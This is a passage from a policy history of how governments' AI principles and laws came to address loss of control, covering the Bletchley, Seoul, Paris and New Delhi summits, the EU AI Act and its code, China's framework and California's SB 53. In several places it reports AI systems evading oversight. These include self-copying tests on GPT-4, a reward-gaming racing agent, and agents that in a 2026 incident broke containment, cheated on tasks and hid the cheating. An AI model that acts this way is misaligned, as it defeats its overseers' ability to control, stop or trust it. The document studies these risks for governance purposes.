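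- GIZ, the German aid agency, which managed that work through its FAIR Forward programme.
- The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Rwanda, which belongs to a network run by the World Economic Forum. The World Economic Forum says that the centre brought "international insights" into the policy, though an organisation describing its own centre has a reason to be generous.

Rwandans were also heavily involved in the policy, so it was not simply a foreign product. The ministry held eight workshops and consulted more than 120 participants. None of these accounts attributes a particular sentence to an adviser.

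GIZ had the best opportunity of all the advisers to spread ideas, because it works with many governments at once. Its FAIR Forward programme supported a playbook with a network of African and Asian policymakers. The playbook (GIZ, 2025) contains policy tips, profiles of seven countries from Ghana to Indonesia, and a map of their existing policies. An official in Uganda could use it to see what Kenya or India had done. But it appeared two years after Rwanda's policy and six years after the OECD's principles, when the common vocabulary was already well established.

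The evidence that consultants spread the wording is therefore weak. Governments could download the HLEG's and the OECD's texts for free, and the wording of their principles matches those texts most closely. Advisers may have had more influence on which documents a ministry read, but this would be hard to detect in the final wording.

### Databases, assessments and rankings

Governments that use familiar headings also find it easier to report what they have done. The OECD runs a public database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National officials submit entries and OECD staff edit them. For example, OECD's *The Ultimate AI Launchpad* (2025), the database entry for Malta's strategy, records that a Maltese contact point added it on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it on 14 August.

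The form has standard fields, such as which ministry is responsible and how it consulted the public. The OECD's entry for Malta's ethical framework, *Towards Trustworthy AI*, also has a field for the OECD principles that a policy relates to. A policy on transparency obviously matches one of those principles, but until May 2024 none obviously matched a policy on keeping control of AI systems.

The OECD then uses the entries in its reports on how countries have carried out its principles. The first report drew on the database and on meetings of national experts in 2020 and 2021. For the second, in 2023, the OECD picked example policies for each of its ten principles and recommendations, to encourage "cross-learning" among policymakers. An official looking for a model policy could find one under every OECD heading, but would be less likely to find one on a subject the OECD had left out.

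The form used by the OECD's online policy observatory could have strengthened the common language, but it can't have created it. Malta and Australia copied the HLEG's sentences in 2019, and the observatory didn't open until February 2020. Showing that the form changed a later text would require testimony from the officials who wrote that text.

UNESCO takes a more hands-on approach, using a readiness assessment to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation. The assessment is a long questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, economy, education and technology, and it leads to a country report with policy suggestions. A government that completes it has a list of gaps measured against UNESCO's text, and the easiest way to close a gap in ethical principles is to adopt UNESCO's. But because the questionnaire is based on that text, it is a poor way to discover a danger the text does not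 describe.

Rankings put pressure on governments to have an AI policy document at all. In March 2019, Malta's government announced an "explicit aim" of being among the ten countries with the highest-impact AI programmes (*The first details of Malta's Artificial Intelligence policy*, 2019). The country's digital regulator, MDIA, later counted "improved international rankings" among the strategy's achievements in its *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment*. Rwanda planned to measure its competitiveness every year in an AI readiness index that would build on international indexes.

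The best-known index of this kind comes from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that also advises governments. One measure in the index has been whether a government has published a national AI strategy. Any strategy can earn those points, so a ministry has a reason to finish one quickly and little reason to add an argument that other governments have not made. The firm scores governments on something it can help them write, which is a fair reason for suspicion but not evidence that it gave any two clients the same text.

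### Whether borrowers added anything on control

Governments that borrowed wording mostly covered the same subjects as their sources, and sometimes fewer. Malta's drafters knew the Asilomar principles and the HLEG's December 2018 draft, which both deal with self-improving AI. But neither Malta's four principles nor its list of five main kinds of risk (bias, transparency, performance, explainability and resilience) covers self-improving AI. The framework does include a principle called "man operates machine", from a European Parliament resolution of February 2019, but presents it as a rule about responsibility.

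Australia's principles went further on goals than the OECD's 2019 principles, which had no equivalent to either of two provisions. Under the first Australian principle, developers should clearly identify and justify an AI system's objectives. The second includes a warning against "failing to maintain alignment between a disclosed purpose and true action". These provisions would have been more useful for OpenAI's boat than anything on fairness or privacy, because someone would have had to write down that the boat's purpose was to win races and then notice that it was doing something else.

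The Australian government probably did not have such cases in mind. It listed the warning alongside deception and surveillance as a threat to people's autonomy, which suggests it was thinking of companies that hide what their products are for. It also wrote that AI should be "aligned with human values", but explained this in terms of rights, democracy and diversity. The wording of the warning still covers a system whose behaviour has drifted from its stated purpose without anyone intending it.

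In February 2024, ASEAN published a safety principle under which people should be able to intervene when AI makes unsafe decisions, or the system should be able to "safely disengage itself". The OECD's text had no such provision until three months later, when the OECD adopted its clause on overriding and decommissioning, but the HLEG's checklist already covered stop buttons. ASEAN's example was a driverless car that injures pedestrians, so it had accidents in mind, and a driver who could take back the wheel would be enough to deal with them.

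In the same guide, ASEAN left out "value alignment", which Singapore had already included in its list of new risks. Singapore first raised it in a discussion paper in June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). ASEAN listed six risks of generative AI: mistakes and anthropomorphism, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, and bias. It still listed the same six in 2025. The omission may not have been a decision about loss of control, since "value alignment" can mean no more than keeping a chatbot's answers in line with local values, but it was the closest item to loss of control on Singapore's list.

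Something similar happened in the United Arab Emirates. Dubai's 2019 AI principles called for ways of governing AGI and superintelligence, and for close monitoring of AI that improves itself, much as the Asilomar principles had. They also promised to give AI systems human values. The national guidelines, the UAE Government's *AI Ethics*, keep that promise as the heading of their principle on human-centred AI, but have no heading on AGI or superintelligence.

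## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit statements that followed

At the start of 2023, few governments' AI principles mentioned loss of control. On 1 November that year, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which did. Australia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among them, and all five had used the common vocabulary in their own documents. Ministers described the danger more fully at the next summit, in Seoul, but the statements from the Paris and New Delhi summits left it out again.

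### How the concern reached ministers

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. Before the release, it had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The centre found GPT-4 ineffective at all three.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did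 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Eight days later, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. He had already heard the concern in person before the extinction statement came out. On 24 May he met the same three company heads, and the joint statement after the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The British government had written about "non-aligned" AGI even earlier, in its 2021 strategy.

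Other evidence shows that the public warnings reached the top of the government. Sunak quoted the extinction sentence in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, and said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. In June his government had chosen Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI models. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI".

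Sunak might have held the summit even without the letters. He said in June that he also wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. There is stronger evidence that the letters influenced the summit's agenda than that they influenced the decision to hold it. One of the first day's sessions was on "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models.

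### What the governments signed at Bletchley

Much of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) could have come from an earlier principles document. The governments wanted AI that was "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and listed transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy among the subjects that needed attention. They added the new material to this vocabulary without replacing any of it.

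The new material in the Bletchley Declaration is in the paragraph on frontier AI. The governments wrote that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Most earlier principles had missed the fault in OpenAI's boat-racing program, but the phrase "alignment with human intent" covers it. In 2017 the European Parliament had demanded human control without explaining how people might lose it. At Bletchley, governments at least outlined an explanation, which is that a system may not do what people intend.

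The Bletchley Declaration takes the explanation only a little further, saying that the problems arise partly because people do not fully understand the capabilities of frontier models and so cannot easily predict them. That is true, but the boat could do nothing surprising except drive in circles, and the fault was in its goal. The declaration does not mention systems that resist correction. It lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of risks such as disinformation as areas of special concern, a list that on its own mainly suggests misuse.

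"Issues of control" is also milder than "loss of control", the phrase the British hosts had used for their session, because it could refer to a brief malfunction. The published text does not show which government, if any, asked for the milder wording.

The declaration's commitments are modest. Governments agreed to:

- identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them;
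- develop policies based on risk in their own countries, which could differ from one country to another;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration puts a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, but only encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. A country could sign it without changing any law. Although the declaration gives a reason for worry, it has no provision for stopping a system. The Pentagon had already required an off switch, but without giving that reason.

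### China's signature and its absence the next day

The Bletchley Declaration was the first summit text on frontier AI that both China and the United States agreed to. The UK government (2023) presented it as a world-first agreement on the technology's risks and opportunities. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The group was much smaller on the second day, when the discussion turned to testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as recognising the need for governments and developers to work together. The list omits China, India, Brazil and most of the other countries that had agreed to the declaration. It doesn't show whether they refused or the hosts never asked them.

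The summit had two lasting products besides the declaration. According to the British government's statement to the UK Parliament, it launched an AI Safety Institute to build public expertise in testing, and commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. That report became the *International AI Safety Report*. The EU also reused the declaration's sentence on control and human intent almost word for word in the AI Act.

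### The G7's clause on models that copy themselves

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (G7, 2023). Japan, which held the G7 presidency, had started this work, called the Hiroshima process. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and lists 11 actions, from testing models to protecting personal data. The G7 described it as building on the OECD principles.

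Under the first action, developers should consider a list of risks when they test their models. The list includes the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", and the OECD text contained nothing similar.

Most of the wording of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct came from voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, which the White House published in July 2023. The commitments included testing whether models could "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". Both documents also tell developers to study a model's hacking abilities, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". A match of 12 consecutive words is unlikely to be a coincidence. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, also describes the code as building on the White House commitments.

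OpenAI, another of the seven companies, had published the results of the self-copying test on GPT-4 that March. So this concern about control very probably passed from researchers to companies, then to the White House and the G7, within about seven months.

The G7's phrase "or training other models" is not in the White House's entry on self-copying. It resembles a footnote that the EU's expert group cut in 2019, about an AGI that builds a successor which no longer shares its makers' values. The G7 named the same kind of activity but did not explain what could go wrong.

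Copying makes a model harder to control because an off switch stops only the machine it is attached to. If a model has put copies of itself on ten other computers, its operators must find all ten to shut it down. But the danger depends on what the copies do. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any goals of their own, and a hacker could order a model to copy itself.

Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* read the clause as tacitly endorsing the view that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which goes too far. The G7 gave self-copying one line in a list that also includes bias and breaches of privacy, and the largest disaster it described was a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

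A keyword search of the code would also mislead, because the code does not mention alignment or people losing control of AI but uses similar terms for other things. The phrase "capacity to control physical systems" is about what AI might control, and "security controls" are measures such as locks and passwords. The code's request that companies report attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards refers to the people and organisations that build or operate AI, which is what the term means in OECD usage.

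Still, the G7 gave developers a more specific task than the governments at Bletchley did. An engineer can test on an isolated network whether a model can copy itself, but no comparable test exists for "alignment with human intent" in general. The two texts also cover different failures, since a model that cannot copy itself could still pursue the wrong goal.

The code has lost prominence since then. In May 2026, an update to the framework for companies to report their compliance appeared alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the texts from the G7 leaders' summit in Évian that June did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders' AI commitments were largely about protecting children.

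### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed Bletchley. Their main texts treat control very differently:

| Text | Wording on control | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Systems that "evade human oversight" | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
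| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Signed | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the summit statement that describes the danger in the most detail. They wrote that severe risks could come from an AI system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misalignment" of highly capable systems. Their statement covered, in substance, the problem of interruptibility that Nick Bostrom had raised with the White House in 2016.

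China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was one of 16 companies that made separate safety commitments there. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* summarizes the summit series in one line, with Bletchley about existential risk, Seoul about innovation and security, Paris about economic and social effects, and New Delhi about development and inclusion. It attributes the changes to the character of each host. The summary is a fair guide to the themes, but it does not show that the strongest wording on control came from Seoul.

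France called its February 2025 meeting an "AI Action Summit". The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered access to the technology, jobs and energy use. It praised the safety work done at Bletchley and Seoul but left out what either summit's text had said about control. Less than two weeks earlier, Bengio's group had published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which had a section on loss of control, so ignorance can't explain the omission.

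The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but for different reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

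Britain also changed its emphasis. Three days after the Paris summit ended, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They did not present this as abandoning the problem of control, and the institute continued to research it.

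### What New Delhi left out

India held the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and cheaper access to AI. It does not contain the words "control", "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley Declaration, which is about as long, used "risk" or "risks" more than a dozen times.

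At Bletchley, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The shared wording is too short to prove that the Indian drafters were adapting the earlier sentence, but the later one refers to security aspects instead of risks and no longer describes the work as urgent.

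The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the summit where governments took up the text. Its section on secure and trusted AI is the same as in the final version, so negotiators did not remove a passage on loss of control in those last days. But the Council labelled the draft as revised, so an earlier version existed. Without that version, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether drafters had once included it.

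More governments backed the New Delhi declaration than any earlier one. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The declaration's attached list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

Governments had little reason to refuse the declaration, which contains no concrete commitments and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The United States had rejected the Paris text and China had rejected the Seoul text, but both accepted this one. Leaving out contested subjects probably helped, though four summits are too few to establish that a text must omit control to win broad support. Bletchley is a counterexample, since both countries accepted a declaration that included a sentence about control.

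The Indian hosts explained their choice of subjects by saying that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Many governments agreed with that order of priorities. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That choice is understandable for a country without the computers or engineers to develop advanced AI, but a system that escaped its operators might not stay in the country that built it.

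### The nearest thing to a shared definition

No summit text defines loss of control. The closest governments have to a shared definition is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts wrote the report, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations backed it, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report makes no policy recommendations, and governments that nominated advisers did not thereby promise to use the definition in law or agree that loss of control is likely.

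*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This wording comes from the 2025 edition of the report, but the report's writers had replaced that definition six months earlier. ASEAN had similarly kept an old OECD definition of AI after the OECD changed it.

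The Singapore text also adds that people could lose control of AI because somebody deliberately released a highly autonomous system, a cause that is easy to overlook. The system might be doing exactly what that person wanted, so checking its alignment with their intent would not help.

In September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The loss need not be permanent. A system that broke out of its test environment for a weekend could meet this definition, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would exclude it if people could regain control at a reasonable cost. Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so even the experts closest to governments have not settled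 on one threshold.

### The UN panel and the Hugging Face breach

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members from all regions. Its first annual report, presented in July 2026, found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind, according to Tanner and colleagues. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

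The September brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had named the same three factors but judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

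The two findings are compatible if the breach, which people did stop, was a small and reversible example of something that could become much worse. The panel concluded that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a reason for confidence.

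*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* gave more detail two days later. Bengio said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment "to cheat on assigned tasks", launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. OpenAI's boat had also scored well without doing its task, but it could not leave the game or hide that it was on fire. Bengio had signed both public warnings in 2023, so he was not a neutral observer, though the panel's findings did not rest on his opinion alone.

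The panel's brief is the clearest text on loss of control published under the UN's name, but it does not commit governments to anything. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Governments' own texts have a different emphasis. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes of the July meeting as global divides, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American delegate there emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

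Governments have also disagreed about whether the UN should lead. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the EU. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the division was over the UN's role in discussions of AI, so the votes against the draft do not show opposition to keeping AI under control.

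### Britain returns to the subject

Five days after the UN vote, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that people always retain control over AI systems, according to the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The European Parliament had made almost the same demand in 2017. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that on 4 December the King and technology leaders unveiled principles meant to prevent "existential risks" from AI, though these are not a government text.

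The next summit in the Bletchley series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's two priorities as spreading the benefits of AI and encouraging its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Loss of control could come under the second, but the organisers have not named it.

Britain may have a better opportunity at the G20. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, and that it will need the support of both the United States and China. The G20's ministers copied their 2019 AI principles from the OECD, so those principles contain nothing on loss of control for Britain to build on.

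## Loss of control in EU, Chinese and American rules since 2024

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments warned of "unintended issues of control" but did not require anyone to address them. The EU and California have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk and report certain failures, or face fines. Chinese officials described the danger more dramatically in voluntary guidance, and the White House obtained promises from six companies.

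### How the Bletchley wording entered EU law

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no special rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states added some, and reached a political agreement in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. In recital 110, part of the preamble, they listed the dangers they had in mind. They took much of the list from two texts that other negotiators had finished that autumn:

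| Earlier text | Recital 110 of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Bletchley: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | The same 14 words |
| G7 code: "capacity to control physical systems" | The same words |
| G7 code: models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | The same words |
| G7 code: harm to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | The same words |

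In the European Commission's *Recital 110*, the negotiators credited only unnamed "international approaches", but the matches leave little doubt about which ones they meant. The line on self-copying, which began as a test researchers ran on GPT-4, was in the preamble to a European law by mid-2024.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. The articles on general-purpose models, which do impose duties, refer to "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, but never to loss of control. A provider must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave (recital 114, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, it must report any serious incident to the Commission and national authorities without undue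 delay. A company's lawyers could have read all of these duties without concluding that the company had to study whether people might lose control of its model.

### What the EU code asks of a company

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, removes that doubt. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission after several rounds of comments from companies, governments and civil society. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls it the world's first major effort of its kind to turn high-level language on AI safety into practice. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show it another way.

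The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists several ways this could happen. A model's behaviour might not match human intent or values, or the model might deceive people, resist changes to its goals, seek power, copy or improve itself, or build other AI models on its own. The EU's earlier expert group had cut its explanation of self-improving AI in 2019, so self-improving AI returned to an official EU text after six years.

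The word "reliably" makes this definition fairly broad. Suppose a model ignores one shutdown command in a hundred, and its operator is running 1,000 copies. After a command to stop them all, about ten would still be running. This would count as loss of control under the code. It would not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, because the operator could probably stop those ten by cutting the power.

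Signatories assess the four risks before each major decision, such as a large training run or the release of a new model, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. The process has four steps:

1. **Identify** the systemic risks the model could pose, always including loss of control.
2. **Analyse** each one, using tests of the model and other evidence, to estimate how likely and how severe it is.
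3. **Decide** whether the risk is acceptable, by criteria the company has set in advance.
4. **Reduce** any risk that is not acceptable, then go through the steps again.

A company has to repeat the process until every risk is acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. If it can't, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. The third step is the weak point, because the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable, though the Commission's AI Office can question that decision.

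By the time they put each model on the market, signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's remaining risks acceptable. They usually have to bring in independent evaluators. Testers are also supposed to guard against models that behave differently or hide their abilities during tests. This goes much further than the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which required an off switch but no check on whether a system had learned to avoid it.

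The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's systems, a possibility few earlier rules had allowed for.

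Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, chaired the working group on governance. In 2016, as a member of the European Parliament, she had proposed deleting a sentence about people losing the capacity to control AI. She gave no reason for the amendment at the time, so it is hard to say how far her views changed. But in 2016 no chatbot had hundreds of millions of users, and no one had published tests of whether models would deceive their makers.

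The drafters gave loss of control a firmer place in the code than some of the older themes of AI ethics. Early drafts had included infringement of fundamental rights on the main list of systemic risks, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the final list has only the four. Signatories must still consider whether a model threatens fundamental rights, public health or safety. In studies that counted the themes of earlier AI principles, fairness and privacy were among the most common and loss of control was rare. The code almost reverses that order, mainly because it covers only risks specific to the most powerful models.

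### Which EU duties apply now

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a company to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

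The duties on systemic risk apply to very few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Reaching that number would take about 29 days with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter's drafters wrote that they had assumed only about five to 15 companies would be covered. In mid-2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

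OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still requires Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission counts loss of control among them. In a press release quoted by the security association ASIS International, the Commission gave "risks related to loss of control over the model" as an example of what providers must address.

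The Act also covers a more ordinary kind of control. Under Article 14, people supervising a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The HLEG's checklist covered something close to this in 2019. In November 2025, when the duties on loss of control were already in force, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

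### China: from "controllable" to "loss of control"

Chinese officials used the language of control from the start, but its meaning changed. In June 2019 a government expert committee made "secure and controllable" one of its eight governance principles. It wanted AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" (*kekong*) had long been common in Chinese technology policy, where it often meant equipment that foreign suppliers could not tamper with or cut off. The committee treated controllability as a quality of good technology and did not describe how people might lose control of AI, even in its principle on the risks of more advanced systems.

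In September 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in Chinese and English. The framework describes loss of control more bluntly than any EU or American rule. It lists a risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", in which a system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt to "seize control from humans".

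Four months before TC260 published its document, China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign a statement that warned of AI copying itself and evading human oversight. TC260 then warned of much the same things, so China probably declined to sign more because of the forum or the rest of the text than because it doubted the risk.

TC260's practical advice was much milder than its description of the risk. It listed the risk under ethics, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. The closest measure it proposed was efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Such controls would help with a malfunction in a power grid, but a system that could copy itself and gather resources might keep running on machines its operators could not switch off.

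The second version, published in September 2025, gives the subject more weight. It adds a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control (*shikong*). It calls for strict precautions against any loss of control that could threaten human survival and development, and for people to keep the final decision at critical points in an AI system's operation. Controllability was one quality among several in 2019, but the 2025 version makes preventing its loss a governing aim and pairs that aim with "trustworthy", an adjective the EU had used earlier.

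The 2025 text also uses *shikong* for a different danger, which is losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, so that terrorists might learn from AI how to build them. Here people lose control of information, while the AI does what its user wants. The Pentagon's 2012 directive was similarly ambiguous, since it used "loss of control" mainly for weapons that an enemy might take over.

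Self-awareness appears in both Chinese versions but not in the EU code. Including it confuses the issue, because a system can learn to avoid interruption without being aware of anything. Officials who waited for signs of self-awareness before worrying about control could miss systems that were already hard to stop.

The framework contains China's most vivid warning about loss of control, but neither version is binding. Most of TC260's standards are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for disregarding the framework. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with what chatbots may say, the data that companies train them on, and users' rights.

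### California's law on frontier models

In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, including the one on planning for catastrophic risks, but did not require anyone to plan for such risks. The state moved from principle to law on 29 September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

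Legislators defined a "catastrophic risk" by its results, not by whether a model was aligned or controllable in general. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

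The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of that internal risk, normally every three months. A company may use a model to write code and run experiments for months before any customer sees it, so a model could first escape supervision inside the company.

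Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Two of the four kinds of incident bear directly on control:

- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A test designed to bring out such behaviour does not count.

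The second kind is the most original provision in the law. It applies even if nobody has been hurt, so officials can get a warning while they still have time to act. It also covers the case where most oversight clauses fail, when a system's failures look like successes to the people checking it. But a company can only report deception it has detected, so a model that deceives its monitors well enough would go unreported.

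The law does not define "loss of control", so a court would have to decide whether a model that did not respond to its operators' commands for an hour was out of control or merely faulty. This question is less urgent because the law requires death or injury, which most short-lived failures would not cause.

SB 53 also does not require developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, would have required this for covered models, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. It recognises that a model might evade control, whereas the Pentagon's principle requires an off switch without recognising that risk.

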